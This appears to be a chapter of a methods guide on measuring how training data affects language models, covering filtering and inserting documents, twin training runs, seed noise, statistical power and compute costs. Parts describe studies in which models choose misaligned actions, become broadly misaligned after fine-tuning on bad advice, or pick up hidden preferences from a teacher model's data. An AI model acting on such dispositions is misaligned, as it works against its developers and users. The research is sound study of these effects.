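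Part of the gap may come from how the unfiltered model answers multiple-choice questions. The researchers presented every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option gets a misalignment rate of 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias toward one position, so some of its 45% misalignment rate could reflect that bias rather than a tendency to choose misaligned actions.

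The effect of filtering also depends on what else is in the corpus, as with the two documents about the bridge. Filtering lowered the rate on the article questions by 14 points when the corpus had no alignment documents, but by only 5 points, from 9.2% to 4.2%, when it included them.

### Documents that resemble the test

The last model's corpus contained an average of about 2,800 documents for each article question. In these documents, an AI faces a similar situation, takes the aligned action and has reasons for rejecting the alternative. Training on them is close to training on the answers, much like training on the restated test questions that Spiesberger and colleagues studied. The drop from 45% to 9% on these questions is therefore weak evidence of a general change in disposition.

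The drop from 40% to 6% on the held-out questions is better evidence, but those questions are also fairly close to the training documents. The same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and on overlapping themes. In the published examples, the aligned option often has the AI report something to its developers and accept some disadvantage. A model could do well by learning to favor options that sound like this.

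Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers acknowledge that this may be mainly because the targeted documents resemble the test, though much of the text in stories is also plot and scenery. The alignment documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

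Still, the content of the synthetic documents clearly matters for this test. The two sets are reasonably well matched, covering the same scenarios in similar numbers and formats, yet the resulting models differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the held-out ones. Both sets contain synthetic text about AI, so its mere presence can't explain these differences.

### Error bars without seeds

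Tice and colleagues trained each model once. Their error bars come from eight versions of the prompt, made by combining four wordings with both orders of the options. Before post-training, the standard errors are two points or less. The 14-point effect of filtering is about six standard errors from zero, but those errors cover only changes to the prompt, not differences between seeds. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs, and they cite other work suggesting that language model training is fairly stable across seeds.

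The effect of the alignment documents is the least likely to be due to the random seed. Tice and colleagues trained six models with these documents, adding them to both the filtered and the unfiltered corpus either throughout training, only in midtraining, or only at the very end. Before post-training, all six chose the misaligned action on less than 10% of the article questions. Some of these models share a pretraining checkpoint, so they aren't fully independent, but no similar group of runs supports the 6-point rise from adding misalignment documents throughout training. The 14-point drop from filtering alone comes from comparing one filtered model with one unfiltered model.

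## Inserting data at random and comparing twin runs

Tice and colleagues' filter removed documents based on their content, so the removed text differed from the remaining text in many ways. An experimenter who inserts documents can instead choose at random which ones enter training, which is closer to a randomized trial than any other way of changing the training data. Each inserted document then has a comparable document that was left out, and a single training run can test thousands of them.

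### The coin flip and the paired estimator

The experimenter starts with documents that the model has never trained on and sorts them into pairs with the same source, a similar length and a similar difficulty (how badly the model predicts the text beforehand). For each pair, the experimenter flips a coin to choose which document to insert into the training data and holds out the other. The run trained with the inserted documents (the treated run) is then compared with a twin run that has the same seed and the same data in the same order, except at the positions of the inserted documents.

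Write L(d) for the average log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of document d, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The document's gain is

**gain(d) = L_treated(d) − L_control(d)**

and the estimated effect of insertion is the average over all pairs of

**gain(inserted) − gain(held-out partner)**

Suppose the inserted document's average score is −2.00 under the treated model and −2.07 under the twin, while its partner's is −2.10 under the treated model and −2.14 under the twin. The gains are 0.07 and 0.04, so the estimate for this pair is 0.03. Comparing each document's score under the treated model with its score under the twin removes the effect of the document's difficulty. Subtracting the partner's gain removes any effect the treated run had on similar documents in general.

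The coin flip would make the estimate unbiased even without a twin. The twin trained on neither the inserted nor the held-out documents, so its average score over many coin flips is the same for both, and the two control terms cancel. But documents differ so much in difficulty that the estimate would be very noisy without the twin.

### One exposure in OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, applied this design to OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). AI2 had released the pretrained model, the data for its 50-billion-token midtraining stage, and the finished midtraining run, so the researchers used AI2's run as the twin and trained only the treated run. They reconstructed AI2's data order from its seed and replaced 0.2% of the 4,096-token chunks with documents from 7,814 pairs.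 Most of these documents were scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages or posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Because each document replaced other text, both runs processed the same number of tokens.

To test a first exposure, the researchers needed documents that the model had not already seen. They searched all the published pretraining and midtraining data for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in the candidate documents, and replaced the 156 candidates that had one. The main result comes from 4,832 pairs of documents that passed this search, and each inserted document appeared once.

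One exposure had an effect of +0.0221 nats per token, so the model gave a typical token a probability about 2.2% higher. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers randomly flipped the signs of the pair differences, as if the coins had landed differently. In 100,000 tries, the average was never as large as the real one.

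The matching failed in one group of pairs because the researchers took the text of the inserted papers from LaTeX source files but the text of the held-out papers from PDFs. The twin had trained on neither set, yet its scores separated the two well. When the researchers scored both sets in the same format, the twin's scores no longer separated them. This test is a useful negative control because any difference in the twin's scores between inserted and held-out documents must come from something other than training on them.

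### Spillover

The treated model also assigned higher probability to documents that neither model had trained on. This is spillover, in which training on some examples changes the model's response to related examples it was not trained on.

| Source | Gain of held-out documents | Further gain from being inserted once |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 | 0.0232 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 | about 0.018 |
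| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 | 0.0251 |

An inserted arXiv paper therefore gained about 0.065 nats per token, and it would have gained nearly two thirds of that even if the coin flip had picked its partner instead. Across all sources, comparing inserted documents only with the twin run would have roughly doubled the estimated effect. A separate pool of arXiv papers outside the pairs gained 0.0440 nats per token, so the spillover isn't due to how the researchers chose the partners.

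The likely cause is that arXiv papers supplied about 90% of the inserted tokens, so the treated model had more practice with scientific writing. But the two runs also differed in hardware and software. AI2 used 256 processors, while Banaei and colleagues used 16 and different code for part of the calculation. They acknowledge that these differences could explain some of the shift. Random variation between seeds is a much less likely explanation, because two AI2 runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 nats on average on text from outside the experiment. Retraining on AI2's original data with the new hardware and software would show how much of the gain comes from the setup.

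The paired estimator subtracts spillover, which is appropriate for testing whether a model trained on a particular document but wrong for most questions about behavior. Suppose the customer-service company flips a coin to decide which of its transcripts enter training. If agreeable replies make the model agreeable to everyone, it will also become more likely to produce the agreeable replies in the held-out transcripts, and the paired difference will subtract the effect the company wants to measure. Coin flips within a run can isolate a document's effect on how the model handles that document, but the company still has to compare whole runs to measure a behavior that generalizes.

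The estimate is also specific to this set of insertions. Each document entered training with thousands of others, and its effect might have been different if it had entered alone.

### One document or a collection

Membership inference means determining whether a model was trained on a given text. It matters for copyright disputes and for detecting leaked test questions. The OLMo 2 experiment shows how hard this is for a single document, even with a nearly ideal twin for comparison.

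If we pick an inserted document and a held-out one at random, the inserted one has the higher gain 76.7% of the time. If we use only the treated model's log-probabilities and not the twin's, the figure is 51.9%, barely better than a coin flip. Even with the twin, the gain is not strong enough evidence to accuse anyone of training on a document, because a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of held-out documents catches only 3.8% of inserted ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be false alarms.

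The effect averages 0.0221, but its standard deviation across pairs is 0.0309, so a single pair can't reliably show that the model trained on the collection. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces the standard deviation of the average to about 0.009, which gives an 80% chance of detection. Replacing the twin with AI2's run from another seed raises the number of pairs needed to 14, and replacing it with the checkpoint from before midtraining raises it to 87.

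These small numbers depend on having held-out documents of the same kind. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers with StackExchange posts. Neither had been used in training, but the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. A larger collection would not help, because averaging over more documents doesn't remove spillover.

Single documents of some types are easier to detect. With a separate threshold for each type, the test detected 52% of inserted StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers, although the average effects were similar. The posts are short and often formulaic, and their scores vary much less.

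### Repetition and dilution

The effect of inserting an arXiv paper grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.080 for four, 0.16 for eight and 0.73 for 32. With 32 copies, a typical token was about twice as likely as it would have been without them. The test detected 41% of papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, again with a 1% false alarm rate. Both detection rates are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies.

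Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, also randomized the number of copies, but in models they pretrained from scratch. Hubble is a suite of open models for studying memorization. The core models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and each combination comes in a standard and a perturbed version. The perturbed models trained on the same corpus as the standard ones, with extra text inserted, including book passages, invented biographies and questions from standard tests. The researchers randomly assigned most of these items to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The items with zero copies serve as the held-out group.

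The copy counts would have been wrong if the original corpus already contained some of the items, so the researchers removed documents from the corpus that matched long items and dropped any short items that appeared in it. The inserted text made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

The main result is that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every task than the one trained on 100 billion. An experiment that inserts 16 copies of a document into a small corpus will therefore tend to show more memorization than 16 copies would produce in a large one.

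Wei and colleagues also checked whether the different kinds of inserted text affected each other. They trained three smaller models, inserting only copyrighted text in one, only private information in another and only test questions in the third. On its own kind of text, each model behaved like the model with all three kinds inserted. This suggests that the kinds interfere little with each other, but it cannot show whether texts of the same kind do, such as two biographies or two test questions. The spillover among arXiv papers in OLMo 2 suggests that similar texts can affect each other.

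The test questions in Hubble showed little spillover. In three of the tests, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the inserted questions. On questions from the same tests that were never inserted, the perturbed models were usually no better than the standard ones, and on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, they were worse. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found that restating half of a benchmark's questions improved accuracy on the other half, but restated questions made up 5% of their fine-tuning data, a far higher concentration than in Hubble. Accuracy is also a coarser measure than log-probability, so it could easily miss a shift as small as the one in OLMo 2.

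Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers use the same technique on their own models by inserting some test questions into the training data at known rates. The inserted questions show what memorization looks like in that model, and ten examples were enough to calibrate a simple detector. The developer can then give less weight to any other test question that the model seems to have memorized.

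The researchers tested this with the Hubble models, using the standard model's score as the correct value. Giving less weight to memorized questions works if contamination is random. If mostly hard questions leaked, this reweighting makes the test too easy, and the developer must also estimate how the model would have answered the leaked questions. The standard and perturbed models also sometimes gave different answers to questions that were in neither model's training data, so the standard model's answer to any one question is an imperfect guide to how the perturbed model would have answered without contamination.

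### When the measurement happens

Banaei and colleagues scored the inserted documents at 24 checkpoints during OLMo 2's midtraining and found that the model had forgotten a great deal. Scores from the end of midtraining alone would not have revealed this, because by then documents inserted early had about as much effect as documents inserted late.

| When the document entered training | Effect at the next checkpoint (nats per token) | Share left at the end |
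|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% |

Multiplying across either row gives about 0.018. The learning rate fell steadily to zero over the 23,852 updates, so early documents changed the model more, but their effects had longer to fade, and the two tendencies nearly canceled. The model probably forgot even more than the table shows, because the first checkpoint after an insertion came about 500 updates later on average, when some of the effect had already faded. The checkpoints from before a document entered training serve as a negative control, and in them the paired difference was within 0.0011 nats of zero.

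*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), a study of the Pythia models, also found that the immediate effect of training on a text is stronger earlier in training. In Hubble, however, the final model had not memorized text that Wei and colleagues inserted only in the first quarter of training. It memorized text inserted only in the last quarter more strongly than the same text spread over the whole run. One possible reason for the difference is that Hubble's learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak instead of to zero, so late text could still change the model substantially.

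An effect could also disappear during post-training. Banaei and colleagues trained the treated model and its twin on the same example answers, then put both through the same preference training and reinforcement learning. The average effect fell to 70% of its size before post-training after the models trained on example answers, recovered to 90% after preference training, and was 89% after reinforcement learning.

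Individual effects were much less stable than this average. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was 0.32, so the documents with the clearest traces were partly different afterward. A change in the likelihood a model assigns to a text also doesn't establish a change in its behavior. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training reversed the apparent effect of the misalignment documents on the model's choices, although the model may well have still assigned their text a higher likelihood.

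### One row of one batch

The OLMo 2 experiment changed 24,081 chunks of training data at once. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, went to the other extreme and changed one row of one batch. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch. The new row had 1,024 tokens, including a 194-token passage that differed between groups:

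- In one group, the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer and whose full name appears four times in the training data.
- Another group got a passage in the same style about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles.
- The third group got random keyboard characters.
- The twins kept the original row.

Each group had the same eight seeds.

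The researchers used gradient matching to keep one passage from changing the model more just because it was more surprising. They measured how much each passage changed the batch's gradient, which determines how the weights move. The two fluent passages changed it by amounts within 0.14% of each other, while the random characters changed it by about 10% more and in a different direction. The comparison between scatological and ordinary answers lacked this more direct kind of matching. The matching is still imperfect because the optimizer rescales the gradient for each weight, so changes of equal size can produce slightly unequal updates.

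To see whether the models had learned a passage, Speck and Shepard compared the two fluent groups. For each seed, they scored the model that had seen the Harrington passage and the model that had seen the Nicol passage on both the text about Harrington and the text about Nicol. Fifty steps after the change, the model that had seen a passage predicted it better in all eight seeds, by an average of 0.039 nats for Harrington and 0.044 for Nicol. At the end of training, the differences were +0.010 and −0.009, neither distinguishable from zero.

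The title *Learned, Then Lost* fits the Harrington passage better than the Nicol passage. For Harrington, the experiment would usually have detected a final effect of 0.025 nats (the minimum detectable effect), so an effect of the original size would probably have shown up. For Nicol, the minimum was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the effect after fifty steps, so the final result is compatible with the model having forgotten the passage completely or not at all. The researchers added these measurements after the main experiment. Their preregistered comparison, of the geometry of the final weights, found no detectable difference between the two fluent passages.

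Comparing each model only with its twin would have been misleading. The largest difference between twins at the end of training, 0.052 nats, came from a model scored on a passage it had not been trained on. The researchers attribute this difference to a drift that all the altered runs shared. All the altered rows also contained the same 830 tokens around the passage, and the twins were not trained on those tokens, so a difference from the twin could not be attributed to the passage. The other fluent group solves this problem much as the held-out partners do in OLMo 2.

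### What bit-identical twins add

Speck and Shepard checked that the four runs with each seed had the same weights before the change. They computed a digital fingerprint of the weights after step 199, which matched in all four runs even though they had used two machines. The training code was deterministic, so only the changed row could have caused later differences between runs with the same seed.

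Giving two runs the same seed does not guarantee this, because the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the rounding. *Forking* (2026) reports that reruns with the same seed already differed by about 0.00001 nats in training loss at the second step. Such differences can grow. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent produced models that varied in performance about as much as models that differed in any other source of randomness.

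Comparing a run with its exact twin proves that the changed row caused the difference between them, but not that the row's content did, because almost any change would have made the runs diverge. In the GPT-2 experiment, the distance between the weights of an altered model and its twin grew until it reached 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. This distance was nearly the same for the drummer, the pianist and the random characters. Over the same period, the advantage on the Harrington passage faded. The distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of what the model learned from an example.

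Even the effect on training loss depends on when it is measured. At step 210, ten steps after the change, the altered models and their twins differed by about 0.00007 nats, which would have suggested that the row hardly mattered. Around step 300, the gap was more than 100 times as large, and by the end it had fallen by roughly a factor of seven to ten.

An exact twin is most useful for studying the effect of one example on one particular model. The OLMo 2 experiment did not need one because it estimated an average over thousands of documents. When Banaei and colleagues replaced the same-seed twin with AI2's run from another seed, the estimated effect was still +0.0221, and the estimates for individual pairs were only slightly noisier.

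## Run-to-run noise and how many runs are needed

The OLMo 2 experiment yielded thousands of data points from one treated run, but an experiment that compares whole runs yields only one per run. The number of runs researchers need depends on the noise floor, the spread of results across runs that differ only in their seed.

### Three sources of variation

A measured rate depends partly on chance in the model's answers, because the model may respond differently each time it gets the same question. It also depends on which questions the researcher happened to ask, and on which of many possible models the training run happened to produce. If R runs all face the same Q questions and give K answers to each, the standard error of the average rate is roughly

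**√(σ_run²/R + σ_question²/Q + σ_answer²/(R × Q × K))**

where each σ is the standard deviation from one source. More questions and more answers leave the first term untouched.

Suppose the customer-service company trains one model, which agrees with false statements about 20% of the time, and asks it 400 questions once each. The rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the remaining variance comes equally from differences between questions and differences between repeated answers to the same question. The standard error of the measured rate is then 4.5 points. Asking each question 100 times lowers it to 4.2, and also using ten times as many questions lowers it to 4.0. Training four more models instead, and averaging the rates of all five, would lower it to 2.4 with the original 400 questions and one answer to each from every model.

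Published error bars often reflect only variation in the answers or the questions. *Projected Distillation* (2026) separates evaluation seeds, which determine the answers sampled from one fixed model, from training seeds, which produce different models. Changing the evaluation seed typically moved scores on the larger tests by about 0.6 points. An error bar based on that variation measures how much one model's score changes when it is tested again. It leaves out the variation between training seeds, which was larger.

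Error bars over questions have the same limitation. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), Gemma-2-2B scored reliably below two other small models on a measure of text overlap when compared across test items. Intervals based on seeds were wider and did not separate any of the models on that measure.

Counting each answer to the same prompt as a separate question can also overstate the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) treats each prompt as one unit, however many answers it produced, because one of the tests has 5,200 answers to eight prompts. In one experiment, Nadaf stopped fine-tuning from changing certain directions in the weights, which reduced a measure of misalignment. The p-value was 0.033 over individual test items and 0.052 over prompts. Nadaf trained each version with a single seed, so neither p-value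 accounts for variation between training runs.

Some of Nadaf's other intervals do include a term for seeds. One experiment compared a model fine-tuned on bad data from four subjects with a merge of four models, each fine-tuned on one subject. The mixed data raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than merging did, with an interval of 9.3 to 16.0. The seed term covers the noise from retraining the four single-subject models. Each of those models was trained only once, so the term relies on a pooled standard deviation instead of repeat runs.

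### Seed repeats as a control

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They spent weeks trying to improve accuracy with new datasets and training recipes before they tested how much the score varied by itself. They then trained one version of a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds, keeping everything else the same:

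| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Logic score (%) | Answers without the requested final line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3 |

Across runs, the standard deviation was 4.4 points and the range was 7.7 points. Every effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured was smaller than that range, and they withdrew five conclusions.

For a test with 1,000 questions, the researchers would normally have quoted an error bar of ±3.4 points. They describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as their other figures suggest, the standard deviation is about 1.7, and the standard deviation across seeds was about 2.6 times that. All three models answered the same questions, and the researchers always took the most likely next token, so neither the choice of questions nor random token sampling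 can explain the spread.

Two runs scored almost the same and a third scored far lower, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. If so, the average of a few runs would depend heavily on whether one of them had failed. Much of the drop may also have been a formatting problem, since the low-scoring model often left out the line that the scorer looks for.

Other measurements hardly changed. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words. The share of Greek had little room to vary because it was near its ceiling, but the similar lengths are good evidence that some behaviors are much less sensitive to the seed than accuracy is. A noise floor measured for one behavior therefore can't be used for another.

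### Variation between pretraining seeds

For pretraining, the best public evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine seeds to each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. Each seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were grouped into batches.

Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at around 0.5 on two science tests. If the model picks each of four options equally often, two runs with that kappa give the same answer to only about 62% of the questions. A behavior measured on a handful of questions may therefore vary much more between seeds than a benchmark average does.

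Two of the ten runs at the largest size, and none of the 40 at smaller sizes, had sudden spikes in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. The internal statistics of the two failing runs diverged from the others long before their accuracy fell, but predicting final performance reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Anyone who plans to exclude failed runs should set the rule beforehand and apply it to both treated and control runs, since the suspect data could make failures more common.

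### The minimum detectable effect

Once researchers have an estimate of the noise, they can work out which effects an experiment could find. Suppose they train n pairs of treated and control runs. If s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time is approximately

**(t for the two-sided 5% level + t for 80% power) × s/√n**

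Both t values come from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. They are larger for small n because a few pairs give a poor estimate of s. With s = 4 points:

| Pairs | Sum of the t values | s/√n | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 + 1.061 = 5.364 | 2.31 | 12.4 |
| 5 | 2.776 + 0.941 = 3.717 | 1.79 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 2.365 + 0.896 = 3.261 | 1.41 | 4.6 |

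Training on the customer-service company's suspect transcripts produced 8 points more agreement with falsehoods than training on the neutral ones. Five pairs of runs would usually be enough to detect that difference, but detecting the 1-point difference between the suspect and shuffled transcripts would take about 130 pairs.

Too few runs can also exaggerate an effect. With three pairs and an estimated s of 4, a difference has to reach 9.9 points to be significant. If the true effect is 5 points, any difference that meets this threshold will be about twice the true effect or more.

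The calculation depends on s, which is hard to estimate precisely from a few runs. In the Greek study, three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even with ten runs, the interval would span about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) calculates that one comparison of how evenly speech models perform across accents would need 94 seeds per configuration. Because its estimate of s comes from only six runs, the paper takes 94 to mean "more than anyone will train".

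Pooling repeated runs from several conditions improves the noise estimate if the conditions are about equally noisy. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeats runs for five tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and uses their combined spread to judge 54 tokenizers. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) pools repeats from 16 configurations of small language models and estimates the noise in their loss at 0.0036 nats. An earlier estimate of 0.0102 nats came from a single seed and assumed that most of the effects under study were zero. That assumption was probably wrong, and real effects inflated the estimate.

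Using a noise estimate from a different setup is riskier. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, one comparison needed five seeds in a 460-hour training setup but only one in a 960-hour setup.

### When sharing a seed helps

Giving both runs in a pair the same seed reduces s only if the seed's luck affects them in the same way. If each kind of run has a standard deviation of σ and the correlation within pairs is ρ, then

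**s = σ√(2(1 − ρ))**

With the Greek study's σ of 4.4, s is 6.2 points if the paired runs are uncorrelated and 2.0 if their correlation is 0.9. An s of 4 points, as in the table, would require a correlation of about 0.6. With uncorrelated runs, five pairs could detect only effects of about 10 points or more.

A shared seed should help most when the runs are short and the datasets nearly identical. Deleting examples can easily make the data order differ between runs. Shuffling 6,000 examples and shuffling 5,400 may produce entirely different orders from the same seed. If the software joins documents end to end and cuts them into fixed lengths, removing one document can shift everything after it. Replacing examples in place avoids both problems.

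Training runs can diverge even with the same seeds and data order. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M with its original seeds, data order and training software version, but on 8 processors instead of 32. Subliminal transfer between the original and the copy was only about as strong as between models trained on the data in different orders. They made another copy with newer software and noticed only later that its learning-rate schedule was different.

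Labels on released models can be wrong too. The PolyPythias release includes three additional 160-million-parameter models that were supposed to differ from the original only in their initial weights. Tang and colleagues found that by the first saved step, all three had exactly the original's weights. Comparing their spread would have underestimated the effect of initialization. (The ten runs per size are a separate set, and the three of those they checked did start from different weights.)

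Sharing a seed may also do little to make the random variation in two models similar if the models start out different. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) reports on 25 copies of BERT, an older language model, each pretrained with a different seed. Using one fine-tuning seed for all of them gave a variance within 20% of the variance across five fine-tuning seeds.

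Researchers can check whether pairing worked by comparing s with the spread of the treated runs and the spread of the control runs. If pairing didn't work, the experiment loses only a little sensitivity. With five uncorrelated pairs, the minimum detectable effect is about 16% larger than if researchers analyzed the same ten runs as two independent groups.

### Permutation tests on trained models

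The t formula assumes roughly bell-shaped noise, which is doubtful if some runs collapse. A permutation test doesn't require that assumption or any further training. It shuffles the labels "treated" and "control" among the finished models and checks how often the shuffled labels give a result as extreme as the real one.

Tang and colleagues used one to test whether subliminal learning happens at all between different models. They tried many training settings, and most produced little transfer, so an average could have hidden a real effect in a few of them. They therefore counted exceedances, which are treated students that beat every control:

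1. For each pairing of a teacher model with a student model, they trained students under many settings. Each setting had one control student and usually ten treated ones, each trained on a different teacher's numbers.
2. They found the highest probability that any control in the pairing gave to the target animal, and counted the treated students above it.
3. Within each setting, they picked a student at random to carry the control label, then found the new highest control and counted again.
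4. They repeated the shuffle 20,000 times and compared the real count with the shuffled ones.

Some treated students will exceed all the controls by chance. With 30 settings, 30 controls and 300 treated students, each treated student has about a 1 in 31 chance of doing so if the labels and settings make no difference, so we would expect about ten. Shuffling shows how far above ten the count can go by chance.

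When teacher and student shared a base model, 5,806 of 6,000 treated students beat every control, while in 95% of the shuffles 258 or fewer did. The weakest result was for a preference for lions, tested between models with the same data order but different initial weights. In that case 98 treated students beat every control, just below the shuffles' 95th percentile, which was 100 (p = 0.057).

The test shows that transfer occurs under some settings, but not that it is large or typical. Among models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, 5,010 treated students beat every control, compared with 586 at the 95th percentile of the shuffles. But their median advantage over the matched control was 0.8 percentage points. The shuffles also treat every student as an independent draw, although each teacher's numbers were used to train students under all the settings. This hardly matters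 when the count is 5,806 against 258, but p-values near the threshold may be too low.

To compare kinds of model pairing, the researchers shuffled whole pairings, which is more cautious but leaves fewer possible arrangements. With three pairings on each side there are only 20, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. One comparison in OLMo had this minimum p-value. A similar limit applies to paired runs, where the test randomly flips the sign of each difference. With five pairs, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.0625, however large the effect, while six pairs can reach 0.031.

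A permutation test also assumes that the labels are interchangeable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared six models trained only on reasoning examples, which averaged 73.6%, with nine that also had a second phase that mixed in ordinary conversations, which averaged 66.7%. Shuffling the labels across all 15 models gave a p-value of 0.0008. But the models had trained on different versions of the dataset, which were unevenly split between the two groups. Shuffling only within versions allowed 16 arrangements, and the real one ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125. The effect may still be real, because 16 arrangements cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, but 0.0008 overstates the evidence.

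### Multiple comparisons and preregistration

Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive when no effect exists. Control experiments can quickly add up to twenty tests, because researchers often test several models, datasets, behaviors and checkpoints. Several of the emergent misalignment results on 12 models were significant with only one of two seeds, which shows how hard it is to interpret a list of separate tests.

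One remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold for each test. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* makes 15 comparisons and uses the Šidák correction, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% if the tests are independent. An effect must then exceed 0.0043 nats to count as significant, instead of about 0.0027. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* uses the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method suits a search for datasets worth studying further, but the Šidák correction is safer for claiming that one particular dataset caused a behavior.

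Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if researchers count every comparison they could have reported. Preregistration makes this easier because researchers write down the main measurement, the number of runs and the analysis before seeing the results, as in Speck and Shepard's 32-run study. It also stops them from adding seeds until a result becomes significant.

In Nadaf's experiment with four subjects, the advantage of 12.6 nats was in the log-probability of misaligned answers, which Nadaf had chosen in advance as the main measurement. Subtracting the log-probability of aligned answers reversed the result to −9.2 nats, with an interval from −12.9 to −5.4. Without the advance choice, a researcher could have reported either sign as a reliable finding. But preregistering a measurement doesn't establish that it is the better one, so the effect probably depends on how one measures it.

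### No effect and a small effect

A nonsignificant difference may mean that the data had no effect or that the experiment was too noisy to find one. Kirouane and Petrocheilos predicted that choosing training examples for the structure of their reasoning would beat random selection by more than 2 points. The two models' scores differed by half a point, and they concluded that selection does nothing. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 6.2. A 95% interval would run from roughly −12 to +13 points, so the experiment can't rule out the effect they predicted or a much larger one.

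To show that an effect is small, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how large an effect they would ignore, then check whether the whole 90% interval for the effect falls within that margin in either direction. (A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.) Suppose the customer-service company would ignore any effect under 5 points, and s is again 4. With three pairs, the interval extends 6.7 points either way, so even a measured difference of zero would fail the test. With eight pairs, it extends 2.7 points either way, so a measured difference under about 2.3 points in either direction would pass.

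Tang and colleagues set a margin of 0.25 percentage points before auditing the filter that removed mentions of animals from their students' training text. Another language model judged samples of the filtered text and found references to the target animal in 0.29% of the treated students' passages and 0.09% of the controls'. The interval for the difference excluded zero but stayed within the margin. A small difference can therefore be both statistically significant and equivalent to zero by the chosen standard. This margin was fairly loose, since it was almost three times the controls' rate.

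Nadaf also decided in advance that the advantage from mixing subjects would have to be about 47 nats to matter. The measured advantage of 12.6 nats was reliably above zero but far below that threshold. Its interval fits easily inside ±47, but Nadaf rightly does not claim equivalence, because the single-subject models in the comparison had one seed each. An interval that leaves out some of the variation between runs is too narrow, which makes an effect look more certain than it is and makes it too easy to declare an effect negligible.

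## What control runs cost and how to make them cheaper

Detecting an effect of a few points can take five or more pairs of runs, and whether anyone can afford that depends mostly on the stage of training. *DataDecide*, by Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), uses the standard estimate of the arithmetic that training requires:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four. This estimate leaves out evaluation, crashed runs and the extra computation for long passages.

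Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, which takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations per model. They report that each run used roughly 20,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. This implies about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per processor, around a third of the H100's theoretical peak, which is plausible for a large training run.

Converting operations to GPU hours is less precise than counting the operations, because training speed varies between runs. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens in 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 H100 hours. At Tice and colleagues' training speed, the same run would have taken about 1,660 H100 hours.

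### One run per condition

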